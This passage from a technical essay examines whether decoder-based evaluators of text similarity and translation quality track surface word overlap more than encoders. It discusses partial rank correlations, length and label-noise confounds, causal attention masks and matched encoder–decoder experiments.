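| WMT20 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| WMT21 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| STS-B | 0.09 | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| SICK | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The decoder's correlation is higher in every comparison, but the gap is large only on SICK, where it is nearly 0.3 with either formula. The other gaps range from 0.02 to 0.09.

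### Why inaccuracy alone can't explain a high overlap correlation

The decoders were less accurate than RoBERTa, but random error does not explain their higher overlap correlations, because it would lower them. Suppose an evaluator's score is the human label plus noise unrelated to the text. The noise spreads the scores out but does not make them track BLEU more closely, so the correlation with BLEU falls, reaching zero when the score is pure noise.

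We can estimate what random error would have done to the decoder. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, Kendall's tau and Pearson's correlation r are related by

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$$

On SICK, the decoder's tau of 0.530 with the labels corresponds to an r of about 0.74, and the labels' tau of 0.354 with BLEU corresponds to an r of about 0.53. If the decoder's scores were just the labels plus noise unrelated to BLEU, their correlation with BLEU would be the product of these two r values, 0.39, which converts back to a tau of about 0.26. The actual tau was 0.552. For RoBERTa, the same calculation predicts a tau of 0.30, and the actual value was 0.363. These conversions assume normality, and SICK's ratings won't be exactly normal, but only a very large departure could explain the difference between the decoder's predicted and actual tau, so its errors must be related to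 BLEU in some way.

The same calculation shows that partial tau isn't zero for a noisy copy. Replacing the decoder's actual overlap correlation with the predicted 0.26 gives a partial tau of about 0.09, and doing the same for RoBERTa also gives about 0.09. So completely random errors would account for about half of RoBERTa's partial tau of 0.18 on SICK, but only about a fifth of the decoder's 0.46.

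Korn (1984), in *The Ranges of Limiting Values of Some Partial Correlations under Conditional Independence*, pointed out that even with unlimited data, Kendall's partial tau need not approach zero when two variables are related only through a third. This is because some pairs are easier to order than others, so the evaluator and BLEU tend to succeed on the same ones. Both will probably order two items correctly if people rated them 5 and 1, but both may struggle if the ratings were 3.1 and 3.0. Nelson and Yang (1988), in *Some properties of Kendall's partial rank correlation coefficient*, also give examples in which the statistic is hard to interpret. Testing whether a partial tau differs from zero is therefore not very informative here. Comparing two evaluators on the same items, or each with its own noisy-copy value, is more useful.

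### Text length as a hidden common cause

Two scores can agree because both depend on something else. For translation, length is an obvious candidate, since MQM penalties and edit distance both add up over a text unless they are divided by its length. For example, a 20-word translation might have one minor error and be 30 edits from its reference, while a 60-word translation has three minor errors and is 90 edits from its reference. The two have the same number of errors and edits per word, but both undivided scores rank the shorter one higher.

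An evaluator trained on such labels can learn to give long texts lower scores, and some evaluators do so even when the texts have no errors. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) joined consecutive segments of high-quality human translations from ten language pairs into increasingly long passages. All six evaluators they tested scored five-segment passages lower than single segments in every language pair. For MetricX-24, a tuned evaluator, the drop was between 4 and 8 points on a 100-point scale, where one minor error lowers the score by 4. They traced this drop to MetricX-24's training data, which contained few long translations without errors.

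Those evaluators worked without references. With references the penalty was smaller but did not disappear, so the reference-based models that Kasahara and Kawahara tuned on MQM labels may well have learned something similar. That would explain why edit distance, which ignores what words mean, did so well in their results while BLEU did not. Edit distance had a tau of 0.345 with the WMT20 labels, the same as BLEURT-20, and 0.340 with the WMT21 labels, compared with 0.323 for BLEURT-20. BLEU, which measures overlap as a proportion of the candidate's length, had only 0.109 and 0.120. If edit distance did so well because of shared wording, BLEU's correlations should have been higher too.

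Controlling for the labels removes only the part of the length effect that the labels contain. If an evaluator penalises length more than people do, the extra penalty stays in the partial correlation. This is a plausible reason why RoBERTa and the decoder both have a partial correlation of about 0.45 with edit distance on WMT21 but much lower ones with BLEU. I would not count the edit-distance figures for translation as evidence about wording until someone checks this.

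Dividing edit distance by text length would be the simplest check. Another is to add length, l, as a second control by applying the partial formula again to correlations that already allow for the labels:

$$\tau_{mo\cdot gl} = \frac{\tau_{mo\cdot g} - \tau_{ml\cdot g}\,\tau_{ol\cdot g}}{\sqrt{(1-\tau_{ml\cdot g}^2)(1-\tau_{ol\cdot g}^2)}}$$

This needs each score's correlation with length, which Kasahara and Kawahara do not report.

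A third option is to compare only translations of the same source sentence. Deutsch and colleagues distinguish this grouped calculation from a pooled one, which also compares translations of different sentences. A pooled correlation can also reflect differences between the source sentences, such as length and difficulty. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) introduces deliberately handicapped evaluators, called sentinels, to expose such problems. One sentinel receives only the source text, so it gives every translation of a sentence the same score and can't rank them.

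Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, compared that sentinel with ordinary evaluators on English-to-German data from 2024. The sentinel's Pearson correlation with the human scores was 0.262 when all translations were pooled, while BLEU's was 0.149. When translations were grouped by source, the sentinel's correlation fell to zero and BLEU's rose to 0.196. A pooled correlation between an evaluator and edit distance could likewise depend heavily on the source sentences. Kasahara and Kawahara do not mention grouping, so they probably pooled their translations.

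Grouping leaves some length effects in place, because translations of the same sentence also differ in length. Zhang and colleagues paired shorter and longer translations that two professional annotators had judged equally good. For translations out of English, MetricX-24 preferred the shorter one 56% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a prompted judge, did so 41% of the time. Grouping also doesn't help on SICK or STS-B, where the items are separate sentence pairs rather than competing versions of one text. Researchers can isolate the effect of wording more directly by regressing scores on several linguistic factors at once or by using challenge sets.

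### Noisy labels and narrow label ranges

Human labels are an imperfect record of quality, and the partial correlation can only remove what they capture. Suppose, in terms of Pearson's correlation, that an evaluator and BLEU each correlate 0.7 with true quality and have nothing else in common. They then correlate 0.49 with each other. If the labels were perfect, the partial correlation would be zero. If the labels correlate only 0.8 with true quality, the evaluator and BLEU each correlate 0.56 with the labels, and the partial correlation is

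$$\frac{0.49 - 0.56^2}{1 - 0.56^2} \approx 0.26$$

with no bias whatsoever. Noise lowers the label baseline too. In this example, an evaluator that measured true quality perfectly would correlate 0.7 with BLEU, the labels only 0.56, and the perfect evaluator would look biased.

The noise in translation labels is considerable. Zhang and colleagues note that professional annotators often disagree about minor errors, which are worth one point each. Dilanni and Deutsch treated second and third rounds of expert annotation as if they were evaluators and checked how well they predicted the first round. On English-to-German data from 2023, the pairwise accuracy measure that WMT used ranked them fifth and eighth, behind several automatic evaluators. (A different statistic, which takes the size of score differences into account, ranked them first and second.)

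Label noise can't easily explain the SICK result, though. If RoBERTa and the decoder both tracked true quality with random errors, the more accurate model would have the higher correlation with BLEU. RoBERTa was more accurate, but its correlation was far lower.

Correlations with the labels also fall when the labels cover a narrow range. If nearly all the translations are good, the remaining differences are small and hard to predict. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* gives an example.

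In that 2024 paper, the pooled correlation between chrF and the human scores was 0.262 for all translations but 0.137 for the high-quality ones. Kasahara and Kawahara's translation labels are also clustered, mostly between 0.9 and 1.0 after rescaling, whereas the similarity labels are spread out.

On a test set of only good translations, the labels' own correlation with BLEU, which is the baseline, may shrink. An evaluator that responds to wording will still do so, and its overlap correlation may not shrink as much. It would then look more biased than on a mixed test set. Comparing two evaluators on the same items avoids this problem, but comparing one evaluator's overlap correlations on WMT20 and SICK does not.

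Restricting the range of overlap can also be useful. Durmus and colleagues selected summarisation systems that were faithful but copied little from the article, so that density could no longer separate good systems from bad ones. DAE's rankings matched human judgements of which system was more faithful for 80% of all pairs, but for 38% of pairs within this group, where density did about as badly. Durmus and colleagues then trained an evaluator so that its internal representation carried as little information about density as possible. It reached 59% within the group and 85% overall. Rankings improved when the evaluator relied less on copying, which is stronger evidence of a harmful bias than the correlation of 0.76 alone.

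### Smoothing, ties and signs

Several routine choices in the calculation can change the result, the first being whether and how to smooth BLEU. The two example sentences in Kasahara and Kawahara's ChatGPT prompt share four words but no two-word sequence, so without smoothing they score zero, the same as two sentences with no words in common.

Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, measured how smoothing affects BLEU's correlation with human judgments. For translations into English, unsmoothed BLEU had a tau of 0.165. The halving rule that SacreBLEU uses by default raised it to 0.224, and the best of seven smoothing methods reached 0.236. Kasahara and Kawahara's BLEU baselines might therefore have been noticeably higher with another smoothing method.

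BLEU scores of zero also create ties. If 60% of sentences scored zero, 36% of all pairs would be tied. An evaluator that ordered all the remaining pairs as BLEU did would then get a tau-a of only 0.64, or a tau-b of 0.80 if its own scores had no ties. Kasahara and Kawahara do not say which variant they used. The percentages above for SICK assume no ties, so they are approximate.

Ties in the labels also complicate the baseline. Deutsch and colleagues report that 23% of pairs of translations of the same source had tied MQM scores in the WMT21 Chinese-to-English data, and 41% did a year later. If an evaluator copied the labels but broke the ties at random, then with 23% of pairs tied, its tau-b with an overlap formula would be about 12% lower than the labels' own, for instance 0.30 instead of 0.34. An evaluator slightly below the baseline is therefore not necessarily less sensitive to wording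 than people are.

The sign of edit distance is easier to get right, but a mistake can have a large effect. Reversing it in both correlations that involve edit distance only reverses the sign of the partial tau, but reversing it in one makes the partial tau meaningless. For RoBERTa on WMT21, using −0.340 as the labels' correlation with edit distance and +0.511 as the evaluator's would change the partial tau from 0.44 to 0.74.

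### Putting an interval on the difference

To judge whether a decoder really has a higher overlap correlation than an encoder, one needs an interval for the difference between them. A paired bootstrap provides one:

1. Draw a random sample of test items, with replacement, as large as the original test set.
2. On that sample, compute the overlap correlation of both evaluators and take the difference.
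3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
4. Sort the differences. The middle 95% of them form the interval.

Both evaluators have to be scored on the same sample each time. If a sample contains many items on which BLEU is a good guide to quality, both correlations will rise, and the difference between them will change much less than either one. On STS-B, each correlation with edit distance has a standard error of about 0.018, and the difference between the two is 0.022. Treating them as independent would give that difference an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.07. If their sampling errors had a correlation of 0.8, the interval would shrink to about 0.00 to 0.04.

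The same resampling works for partial correlations, as long as all three taus are recomputed on every sample. Nelson and Yang found that the jackknife, which leaves out one item at a time, also approximates the distribution of partial tau well. For translation data, it is better to resample whole source sentences with all their translations, because translations of the same sentence are not independent.

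All of this requires the score of every item, not just the published taus. The interval would leave out variation between training runs, so a fair comparison of decoders with encoders would need several runs of each.

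## Why might one-way attention favour surface wording?

The causal mask stops a decoder from using later words to revise its vector for an earlier one. If these unrevised vectors dominate the score, two texts with similar wording could look more alike than they are. Kasahara and Kawahara state the hypothesis in one sentence without a mechanism, so any detailed version, including this one, is a reconstruction. The argument works best for decoders that average all their token vectors. Kasahara and Kawahara used only the last token's vector, which can draw on the whole text, and several other differences from RoBERTa could explain their results at least as well.

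### What the mask prevents

Each layer of a decoder computes a new vector for token i from its current vector and the vectors of the tokens before it:

$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = F\Big(h_i^{(\ell)},\ \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{(\ell)}\, V h_j^{(\ell)}\Big)$$

Here a is the attention weight, V is a learned matrix, and F is the rest of the layer. In an encoder, the sum runs over every token in the text.

In "The bank was steep", the word "bank" could mean a riverside or a business until "steep" settles it. "The bank was closed" begins with the same three words, so a decoder gives each of them the same vector in both sentences at every layer. In an encoder, the vector for "bank" can include information from "steep" at the first layer, and later layers can pass the riverside meaning on to the other tokens.

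The effect on a similarity score depends on the pooling. Suppose that all the token vectors have length 1 and that different ones are at right angles. The two sentences share three of their four decoder vectors, so averaging gives a cosine similarity of 0.75, however different "steep" and "closed" are. Averaging an encoder's vectors can give a lower score because all four can differ. A decoder that keeps only the last vector would give a cosine of 0 in this example.

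### Shared openings

*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings". A decoder's vectors for the first three words are identical in both sentences, so averaging the word vectors makes the sentences look closer in meaning than they are.

To check this on real data, they took human-rated pairs from a set of similarity datasets that includes STS-B and SICK. They split each sentence in half, then selected the 10% of pairs with the most similar first halves and the 10% with the most similar second halves. On all but two datasets, an untuned decoder overrated the first group more than the second. The difference mostly disappeared when they fed in each sentence twice and used only the vectors from the second copy. The mask was still in place, but early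 words in the second copy could attend to the end of the sentence in the first. This is the best direct evidence that one-way attention distorts similarity scores.

However, a bias towards similar openings is narrower than a bias towards shared wording. BLEU gives the same credit for a shared phrase wherever it occurs. "The doctor treated the patient" and "The patient treated the doctor" overlap heavily, but they diverge at the second word, so the mask forces only the first "The" to have the same vector in both. In English, who did what also tends to become clear from left to right. By the time a decoder reaches "patient" in the first sentence, it has already processed "doctor" as the subject and "treated" as the verb, so it's hard to see why the mask would make this pair difficult. If the mask caused the SICK result, the decoders' errors should be concentrated in pairs with shared openings,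 which anyone with the individual scores could check.

The evidence is mostly against another version of the argument, in which early tokens, without later context, stay closer to plain word identity, so comparing two texts becomes more like comparing two lists of words. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained transformers with the same architecture, data and starting weights on different tasks. In the model that predicted the next word, token vectors steadily lost information about which word they stood for, from bottom layer to top. In the model that filled in masked words, this information fell and then recovered in the top two layers, where the model has to reproduce the word.

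*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that a word's vectors varied more between contexts in GPT-2 than in BERT, especially in GPT-2's last layer. A decoder's final vectors therefore probably depend less on the word at their own position than an encoder's do.

### What the last token can recover

Kasahara and Kawahara kept only the last token's vector, and the mask lets the last token attend to the whole text. In "The bank was steep", the vector for "steep" can draw on the ambiguous vector for "bank" at the first layer and come to represent a riverside bank over the remaining layers, without any change to the vector for "bank".

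Springer and colleagues suggest that the last token may inherit errors from earlier tokens, because their vectors were computed without later context. In a long text, the last token would have to resolve every early ambiguity in one vector and a fixed number of layers, whereas an encoder can spread this work across all its tokens.

There is some evidence that a decoder can have too few layers to interpret a word from context and then use that interpretation. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, gave a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 decoder a cue such as "I am holding a fishing rod", followed by "I see a bank", and asked whether the bank was a geographical feature. Accuracy fell sharply when they added unrelated sentences. The question's tokens attended to "bank" mostly in the middle layers, and blocking attention to the cue affected the answer only in about the first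 half of the network. Accuracy rose when they copied the vector for "bank" from a later layer into an earlier one. In many of the failures, then, the model resolved the meaning of "bank" in a layer too late for the question's tokens to use it.

This result limits what we can infer from the last token's access to the whole input, but it doesn't show that the mask caused the problem. The cue came before "bank", so the mask did not block attention to it. The problem was that early layers can't use the output of later ones, which is equally true of an encoder. The model also answered almost perfectly when there were no unrelated sentences, and SICK consists of short, self-contained sentences.

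After tuning, the missing context seems to lower scores only slightly. Springer and colleagues tuned the decoder Mistral-7B with last-token pooling, and it scored 82.0 out of 100 on similarity tasks. Feeding in each text twice raised the score to 82.6. They could not fully explain even this small gain, because the last token already had access to the whole text.

### How a text ends

Last-token pooling has its own weakness, because the vector can depend too much on the final words. When Springer and colleagues added one random token to the end of each sentence, an untuned decoder with last-token pooling became much less accurate at picking the closer of two sentences. On the standard similarity tasks, untuned Mistral-7B scored 34.0 with last-token pooling and 57.0 with averaging. After tuning on about 1.5 million examples, last-token pooling scored slightly higher than averaging, at 82.0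 to 81.5. Kasahara and Kawahara's decoders had only about 5,700 STS-B pairs to learn from.

This could help explain why the decoders followed BLEU so much more closely on SICK than on STS-B. Many STS-B sentences end with a full stop, but SICK sentences generally have no closing punctuation. A decoder tuned on STS-B would often have learned to sum up a sentence at the full stop. On SICK, its score would instead come from the vector at a final word such as "smiling" or "background". Two sentences that end in the same word would then tend to get a high similarity score, and they probably share other words too. This would raise the correlation with BLEU on SICK but change it little on STS-B.

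This explanation is speculative, but one could easily test it by adding a full stop to every SICK sentence and scoring the pairs again with the same decoders. A large fall in the overlap correlation would point to pooling as the cause. The mask would still be indirectly responsible, since it is the reason for pooling at the last token. An encoder that takes its score from a special token avoids the problem, because that token is the same in every text.

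### Training to predict the next word

Pretraining teaches a decoder to use its last vector to predict the next token, not to summarise the text. Ethayarajh found that GPT-2's vectors for words in the same sentence were no more alike than its vectors for random words, whereas in BERT they were more alike. A decoder's last vector may therefore contain little information about the whole sentence until tuning changes it.

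A vector that predicts upcoming words may partly encode the words already used, because words that have occurred in a text are more likely to occur again. Two texts with the same words would then have similar vectors. Still, it isn't obvious that predicting upcoming words favours surface wording. "The doctor treated the patient" and "The physician cared for the sick man" could easily have the same next sentence, so vectors that predict a continuation should be similar for both.

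In *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024) took text vectors from eight embedding models built on decoders and passed them through the layer that normally turns a vector into next-token probabilities. For most of the models, the ten most probable tokens nearly always included at least one from the text itself. Some of the other tokens were related to the text in meaning, such as "birds" for a question about parrots.

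Six of the eight models had a causal mask and two had bidirectional attention, and the pattern appeared in both kinds. The mask alone therefore can't explain it. All eight models started out as decoders trained to predict the next word, so this shared training is a more likely cause. (The experiment did not include an encoder of the BERT type, which would have been a useful comparison.)

Untuned decoders also favour common words that carry little information about the text. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) estimated the vector that would predict words in proportion to their frequency, and identified the directions that contributed most to it. Removing these directions from the text vectors improved scores on a standard embedding benchmark by up to 14.1%. Shared function words could therefore inflate the similarity of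 two texts, but tuning probably reduces the problem. In the experiment by Nie and colleagues, the untuned decoders' top tokens were mostly words like "and" and "the", while those of the embedding models were more informative.

Another feature of decoder vectors seems alarming but probably matters less. In GPT-2's last layer, Ethayarajh found that the vectors for two random words have an almost perfect cosine similarity on average. Suppose that two text vectors consist of the same large component c plus small individual components u and v at right angles to it. Then

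$$\cos(c+u,\ c+v) \approx 1 - \frac{\lVert u - v \rVert^2}{2\lVert c \rVert^2}$$

All the scores are close to 1, but their order still depends on the distance between u and v. Kendall's tau uses only the order, so the scores' closeness to 1 can't by itself produce a high correlation with overlap.

### What else differed between the decoders and RoBERTa

The last column gives the direction in which each difference other than the mask could have pushed the decoders' overlap correlation relative to RoBERTa's:

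| Difference | RoBERTa-large | Cerebras-GPT | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | All weights | LoRA, rank 4 | Probably up |
| Pooling | Not stated | Last token | Up if endings matter |
| Pretraining text | About 2 trillion tokens, with many repeats | 133 billion tokens for the largest model | Up |
| Pretraining task | Filling in masked words | Predicting the next word | Probably up |
| Tokeniser | GPT-2's | GPT-2's | None |
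| Reading the two texts | Not stated | Separately | Unclear |

**Tuning method.** Two models can be almost equally accurate and still differ greatly in their reliance on overlap. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) shows this for fully fine-tuned encoders. Among text pairs with many words in common, it compares the encoders' accuracy on pairs where overlap suggests the right answer with their accuracy on pairs where it suggests the wrong one. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the gap for the smaller of two BERT models was 93.7 percentage points after one epoch and 18.5 after six. Over the same period, its accuracy on ordinary validation data rose only from 83.8% to 84.5%.

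If LoRA changes a model less than full fine-tuning does, it might leave the model at something like the earlier stage. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that, in programming and mathematics, LoRA at the usual low ranks did substantially worse than full fine-tuning, which made changes of 10 to 100 times higher rank. LoRA also preserved more of the original model's abilities, and it might preserve more of the model's tendency to predict the next word too. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that the two methods change the weights in structurally different ways even when they perform equally well.

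There is also evidence that LoRA should have been adequate here. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. STS-B is small enough that rank-4 LoRA on a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has nearly six trainable numbers per training pair. However, the report also found that LoRA did worse when applied only to the attention matrices, even on small datasets, and Kasahara and Kawahara do not say which matrices they adapted.

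Lighter tuning could even reduce reliance on overlap. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021) reports that, before any tuning, a prompted model scored about 62% on a test designed to detect this shortcut, where guessing would give 50%. After tuning on 512 examples, it scored less than 55%. Pairs with high overlap nearly always had the same label in that training data, so overlap was a good predictor of the label for those pairs. STS-B's labels are only weakly correlated with BLEU and edit distance, so tuning on it seems less likely to encourage the shortcut.

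**Pretraining.** The largest decoder has far more parameters than RoBERTa-large, but this is less of an advantage than it appears because RoBERTa-large processed roughly 15 times as much text. The smallest Cerebras-GPT model was trained on only about 2 billion tokens. A model trained on less text will probably be worse at recognising when different wordings mean the same thing, and so rely more on identical words. The comparison is imperfect because RoBERTa was trained on the same texts many times and predicted only about 15% of the tokens.

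Tokeniser differences can't explain the English results, because both models use the vocabulary developed for GPT-2. Different tokenisers could otherwise affect how easily a model matches word forms or spellings.

If RoBERTa read the two texts jointly, that should have reduced its reliance on overlap, but joint reading also makes identical words easier to match and is not enough to prevent the bias. The encoders that Bandel and colleagues tested read the texts jointly, and some still relied heavily on shared words. After six epochs of training to recognise paraphrases, RoBERTa-large was right about 94.8% of high-overlap pairs that were paraphrases but only 23.9% of those that weren't, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

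### An experiment to isolate the mask

A good first test would compare an encoder and a decoder pretrained on the same data. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) released such pairs in *Seq vs Seq*, with between 17 million and 1 billion parameters. The models in each pair share an architecture and training recipe but differ in attention direction and pretraining task. If they had similar overlap correlations after identical tuning, neither difference would seem to matter much. If the correlations differed, a further experiment would have to separate the effects of attention direction and pretraining task.

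Removing the mask from a trained decoder does not cleanly isolate the effect of one-way attention, because the decoder learned its weights with the mask in place. *Causal2Vec* (2025) reports that many decoders do not become better embedding models when the mask is removed.

A better approach would be to pretrain two new models on the same texts, with each text cut at a random point. Both models would learn to predict only the tokens after the cut, and those tokens would attend only backwards, so neither model would have access to the tokens it was predicting. Tokens before the cut would attend only backwards in the first model and in both directions in the second. The models would then differ only in how they process the text before the cut. When used as evaluators, they would process the whole candidate or reference as text before the cut.

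The rest of the experiment could go as follows:

1. Tune both models on STS-B and, separately, on translation labels. Use last-token pooling and averaging, each with rank-4 LoRA and with full fine-tuning. This gives eight conditions for each training set.
2. Repeat every condition with five random seeds, and process the two texts separately each time.
3. Compute the partial overlap correlation with BLEU for every run, on SICK as well as the datasets used for tuning.
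4. Average the difference between the two models over the four combinations of pooling p and tuning method t:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{p,\,t}\big(\tau^{\text{one-way}}_{p,t} - \tau^{\text{two-way}}_{p,t}\big)$$

The average could hide an effect that appears with only one kind of pooling, so the individual differences matter too. The explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Expected partial overlap correlations |
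|---|---|
| The mask itself | Higher for the one-way model in all four combinations |
| Early tokens that lack later context | Higher for the one-way model, mainly with averaging |
| Last-token pooling | Higher for both models with last-token pooling |
| LoRA | Higher for both models with LoRA |
| Pretraining task or data | Similar for both models, and higher than for a RoBERTa tuned the same way |

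Last-token pooling with LoRA is the combination most relevant to the 2023 result, because Kasahara and Kawahara used it. If only averaging gave the one-way model a higher correlation, the mask would still be a source of bias but would not explain what they found.

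## What happens when attention direction is changed and other things are held fixed?

No published experiment appears to have changed the direction of attention in an evaluator and then measured how closely its scores follow BLEU or edit distance. The closest experiments measure accuracy. Models pretrained as encoders usually classify and compare texts more accurately than matched decoders. But when researchers tune the same decoder with and without its causal mask, accuracy barely changes as long as the score comes from the last token. Kasahara and Kawahara's evaluator also took its score from the last token, so the mask alone probably didn't cause their accuracy gap on STS-B.

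### Encoders and decoders with the same training data

Weller and colleagues released Ettin, a collection of matched encoders and decoders in six sizes. Most of the models processed 2 trillion tokens, and the 1-billion-parameter models processed about a third of that. The two models in each pair were trained on the same text and differ only in attention mask and pretraining task, which always change together. The decoder also gets more training signal from the same text, because it predicts every token, while the encoder predicts only the hidden ones, which were 30% of the text for most of training.

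The main comparison uses MNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Weller and colleagues also took each finished model and trained it for another 50 billion tokens on the opposite task, with the opposite kind of attention. (The largest models again got a third of that.) These are the percentages of correct answers after fine-tuning:

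| Parameters | Encoder | Decoder | Decoder retrained as encoder | Encoder retrained as decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 79.5 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| 32M | 83.4 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 82.6 |
| 68M | 87.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.8 |
| 150M | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| 400M | 91.3 | 88.2 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
| 1B | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 90.5 |

The encoder scores higher than the decoder at every size, and the 150-million-parameter encoder beats the 400-million-parameter decoder. Retraining a decoder as an encoder barely changed its score, by −0.1 points on average, compared with an average gap of 2.8 points between encoders and decoders.

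The last column is better evidence about the mask than the failure Weller and colleagues emphasize. Encoders retrained as decoders kept half of their lead over the original decoders. They also beat the decoders retrained as encoders at all six sizes, by 1.0 to 1.9 points. If each model kept its new mask during fine-tuning, as it presumably did, models that could attend only to earlier tokens outscored models that could attend in both directions. On MNLI, a model's long first round of pretraining mattered more than the direction of its attention at the end. It is still unknown whether the mask or the pretraining task made that first round better for encoders.

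The results differ for retrieval, where a model has to find passages that answer a search query. At 400 million parameters, retraining raised the decoder's score from 39.9 to 41.4, compared with 42.2 for the encoder. At 1 billion parameters, it raised the decoder's score from 41.7 to 43.2, almost matching the encoder's 43.4. Retrieval models usually turn the query and the passage into separate vectors, much as Kasahara and Kawahara's decoders did with the candidate and the reference. Retrieval may therefore be a better guide than MNLI to their set-up, where these results suggest that a modest amount of two-way training can remove most of a decoder's disadvantage.

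STS-B would be an even better guide, but Weller and colleagues report STS-B scores only for their encoders, rising from 87.2 for the smallest to 93.2 for the largest. They do not report overlap correlations for either the encoders or the decoders.

MNLI accuracy is a poor substitute for a measure of overlap bias. Bandel and colleagues found that BERT's reliance on shared words can change greatly while its accuracy barely moves.

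Weller and colleagues found that, when filling in pronouns, encoders chose gender-neutral ones more often than decoders trained on the same text, a difference that accuracy doesn't measure.

### One-way training followed by two-way training

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, varied only the pretraining method and kept the attention mask the same when the models were used. They pretrained models of equal size on the same 100 billion tokens, some by next-word prediction with a causal mask, some by filling in hidden words with two-way attention, and some by the first method followed by the second. They then fine-tuned every model with two-way attention and averaged its token vectors.

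Two of their tasks involve comparing texts: MNLI and QQP, which asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. For the models with 610 million parameters, the average accuracies over five fine-tuning runs were:

| Pretraining | MNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction only | 75.5 | 84.1 |
| Hidden words only | 82.6 | 87.0 |
| Next-word prediction for about a quarter of training, then hidden words | 83.8 | 87.3 |

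The first row makes one-way pretraining look worse than it probably is. Those models encountered two-way attention for the first time during fine-tuning, which lasted at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples each. Some of the deficit could come from the sudden switch. On MNLI it grew from 4.2 points at 210 million parameters to 12.5 at 1 billion, whereas the largest Ettin decoder trailed its encoder by only 1.9. (The Ettin models also had far more pretraining, so the switch may not be the whole explanation.)

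In the third row, with the total amount of training held constant, starting with one-way attention gave a better encoder than using two-way attention throughout. Gisserot-Boukhlef and Boizard's team found something similar when they continued training finished models to fill in hidden words. After about 52 billion more tokens, the model that began as a decoder scored 84.0 on MNLI, and the model that had always been an encoder scored 83.3. The latter stayed slightly ahead on question answering, at 67.7 to 66.6.

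This seems to contradict the Ettin result, in which a similar amount of retraining left decoders well behind on MNLI. Weller and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the original pretraining runs differed in length. A decoder gets a training signal from every token, so it learns faster at first, and it may still benefit from that head start after only 100 billion tokens. After 2 trillion, the encoder has had time to overtake it.

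Part of this explanation fits the results from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues. Their decoder led on MNLI by 66.8 to 56.9 after about 12 billion tokens, but trailed by 69.8 to 73.4 after 24 billion. However, the benefit of a one-way first stage did not shrink with longer training. On MNLI it was 1.2 points with a total budget of about 28 billion tokens, 1.0 with 52 billion and 1.2 with 100 billion. It might still disappear by 2 trillion.

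The two experiments also differ in how much retraining the models received. Both used 50 billion tokens, which was half of the original pretraining for Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' models but only 2.5% for Weller and colleagues' Ettin models. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues hid 40% of the tokens during retraining, while Weller and colleagues hid 15%, so the Ettin models made far fewer predictions, a little over a third as many. The Ettin decoders may have had too little retraining to change their behavior.

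More recently, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, adapted two pretrained encoders, ModernBERT and its French counterpart, to biomedical text. They trained one version of each model to predict hidden words throughout. They switched the other to a causal mask and next-word prediction, then returned it to two-way attention and hidden-word prediction for a final period a tenth as long. Both versions used the same data and amount of computation.

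Temporarily switching to one-way training improved the average score on eight French tasks by 2.8 points for the 150-million-parameter model and 1.2 for the 350-million-parameter one. On eleven English tasks, the gains were 0.3 to 0.8 points. Touchent and de la Clergerie think the French gains were larger because the French model had seen little biomedical text before. If so, the head-start explanation could still hold in a modified form, in which one-way training helps when there is a lot left to learn, even if the encoder as a whole is fully trained.

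They also tested which layers the benefit came from. Freezing the lowest eight of the French model's 22 layers during the one-way phase lowered the average score from 61.6 to 59.3, close to the 58.9 of the version that skipped this phase. Freezing seven middle layers had little effect (61.2). The one-way phase had therefore made useful changes to the lower layers, and these survived the return to two-way attention. Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the changes to the training signal of next-word prediction, which covers every token, rather than to the mask itself.

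A period of training with one-way attention can have lasting effects on an encoder, and these can be beneficial. It is unclear whether they include a greater reliance on shared wording, because none of the 19 tasks, which include finding disease names and classifying medical records, involves judging whether two texts mean the same thing. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues include such tasks but report only accuracy.

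### Removing the mask from a trained decoder

A more direct approach is to start with one trained decoder and change what its tokens can attend to. The original pretraining can't explain any difference, because the starting weights are identical.

*LLM2Vec* (2024) presents a recipe for turning decoders into text encoders, and its first step is to remove the mask. With no further training, this made most of the models worse at producing text vectors. The next step is a short round of training called masked next-token prediction, which works as follows:

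1. Hide some of the tokens in a text.
2. Let every token attend to every other token.
3. Predict each hidden token at position i from the vector at position i − 1.

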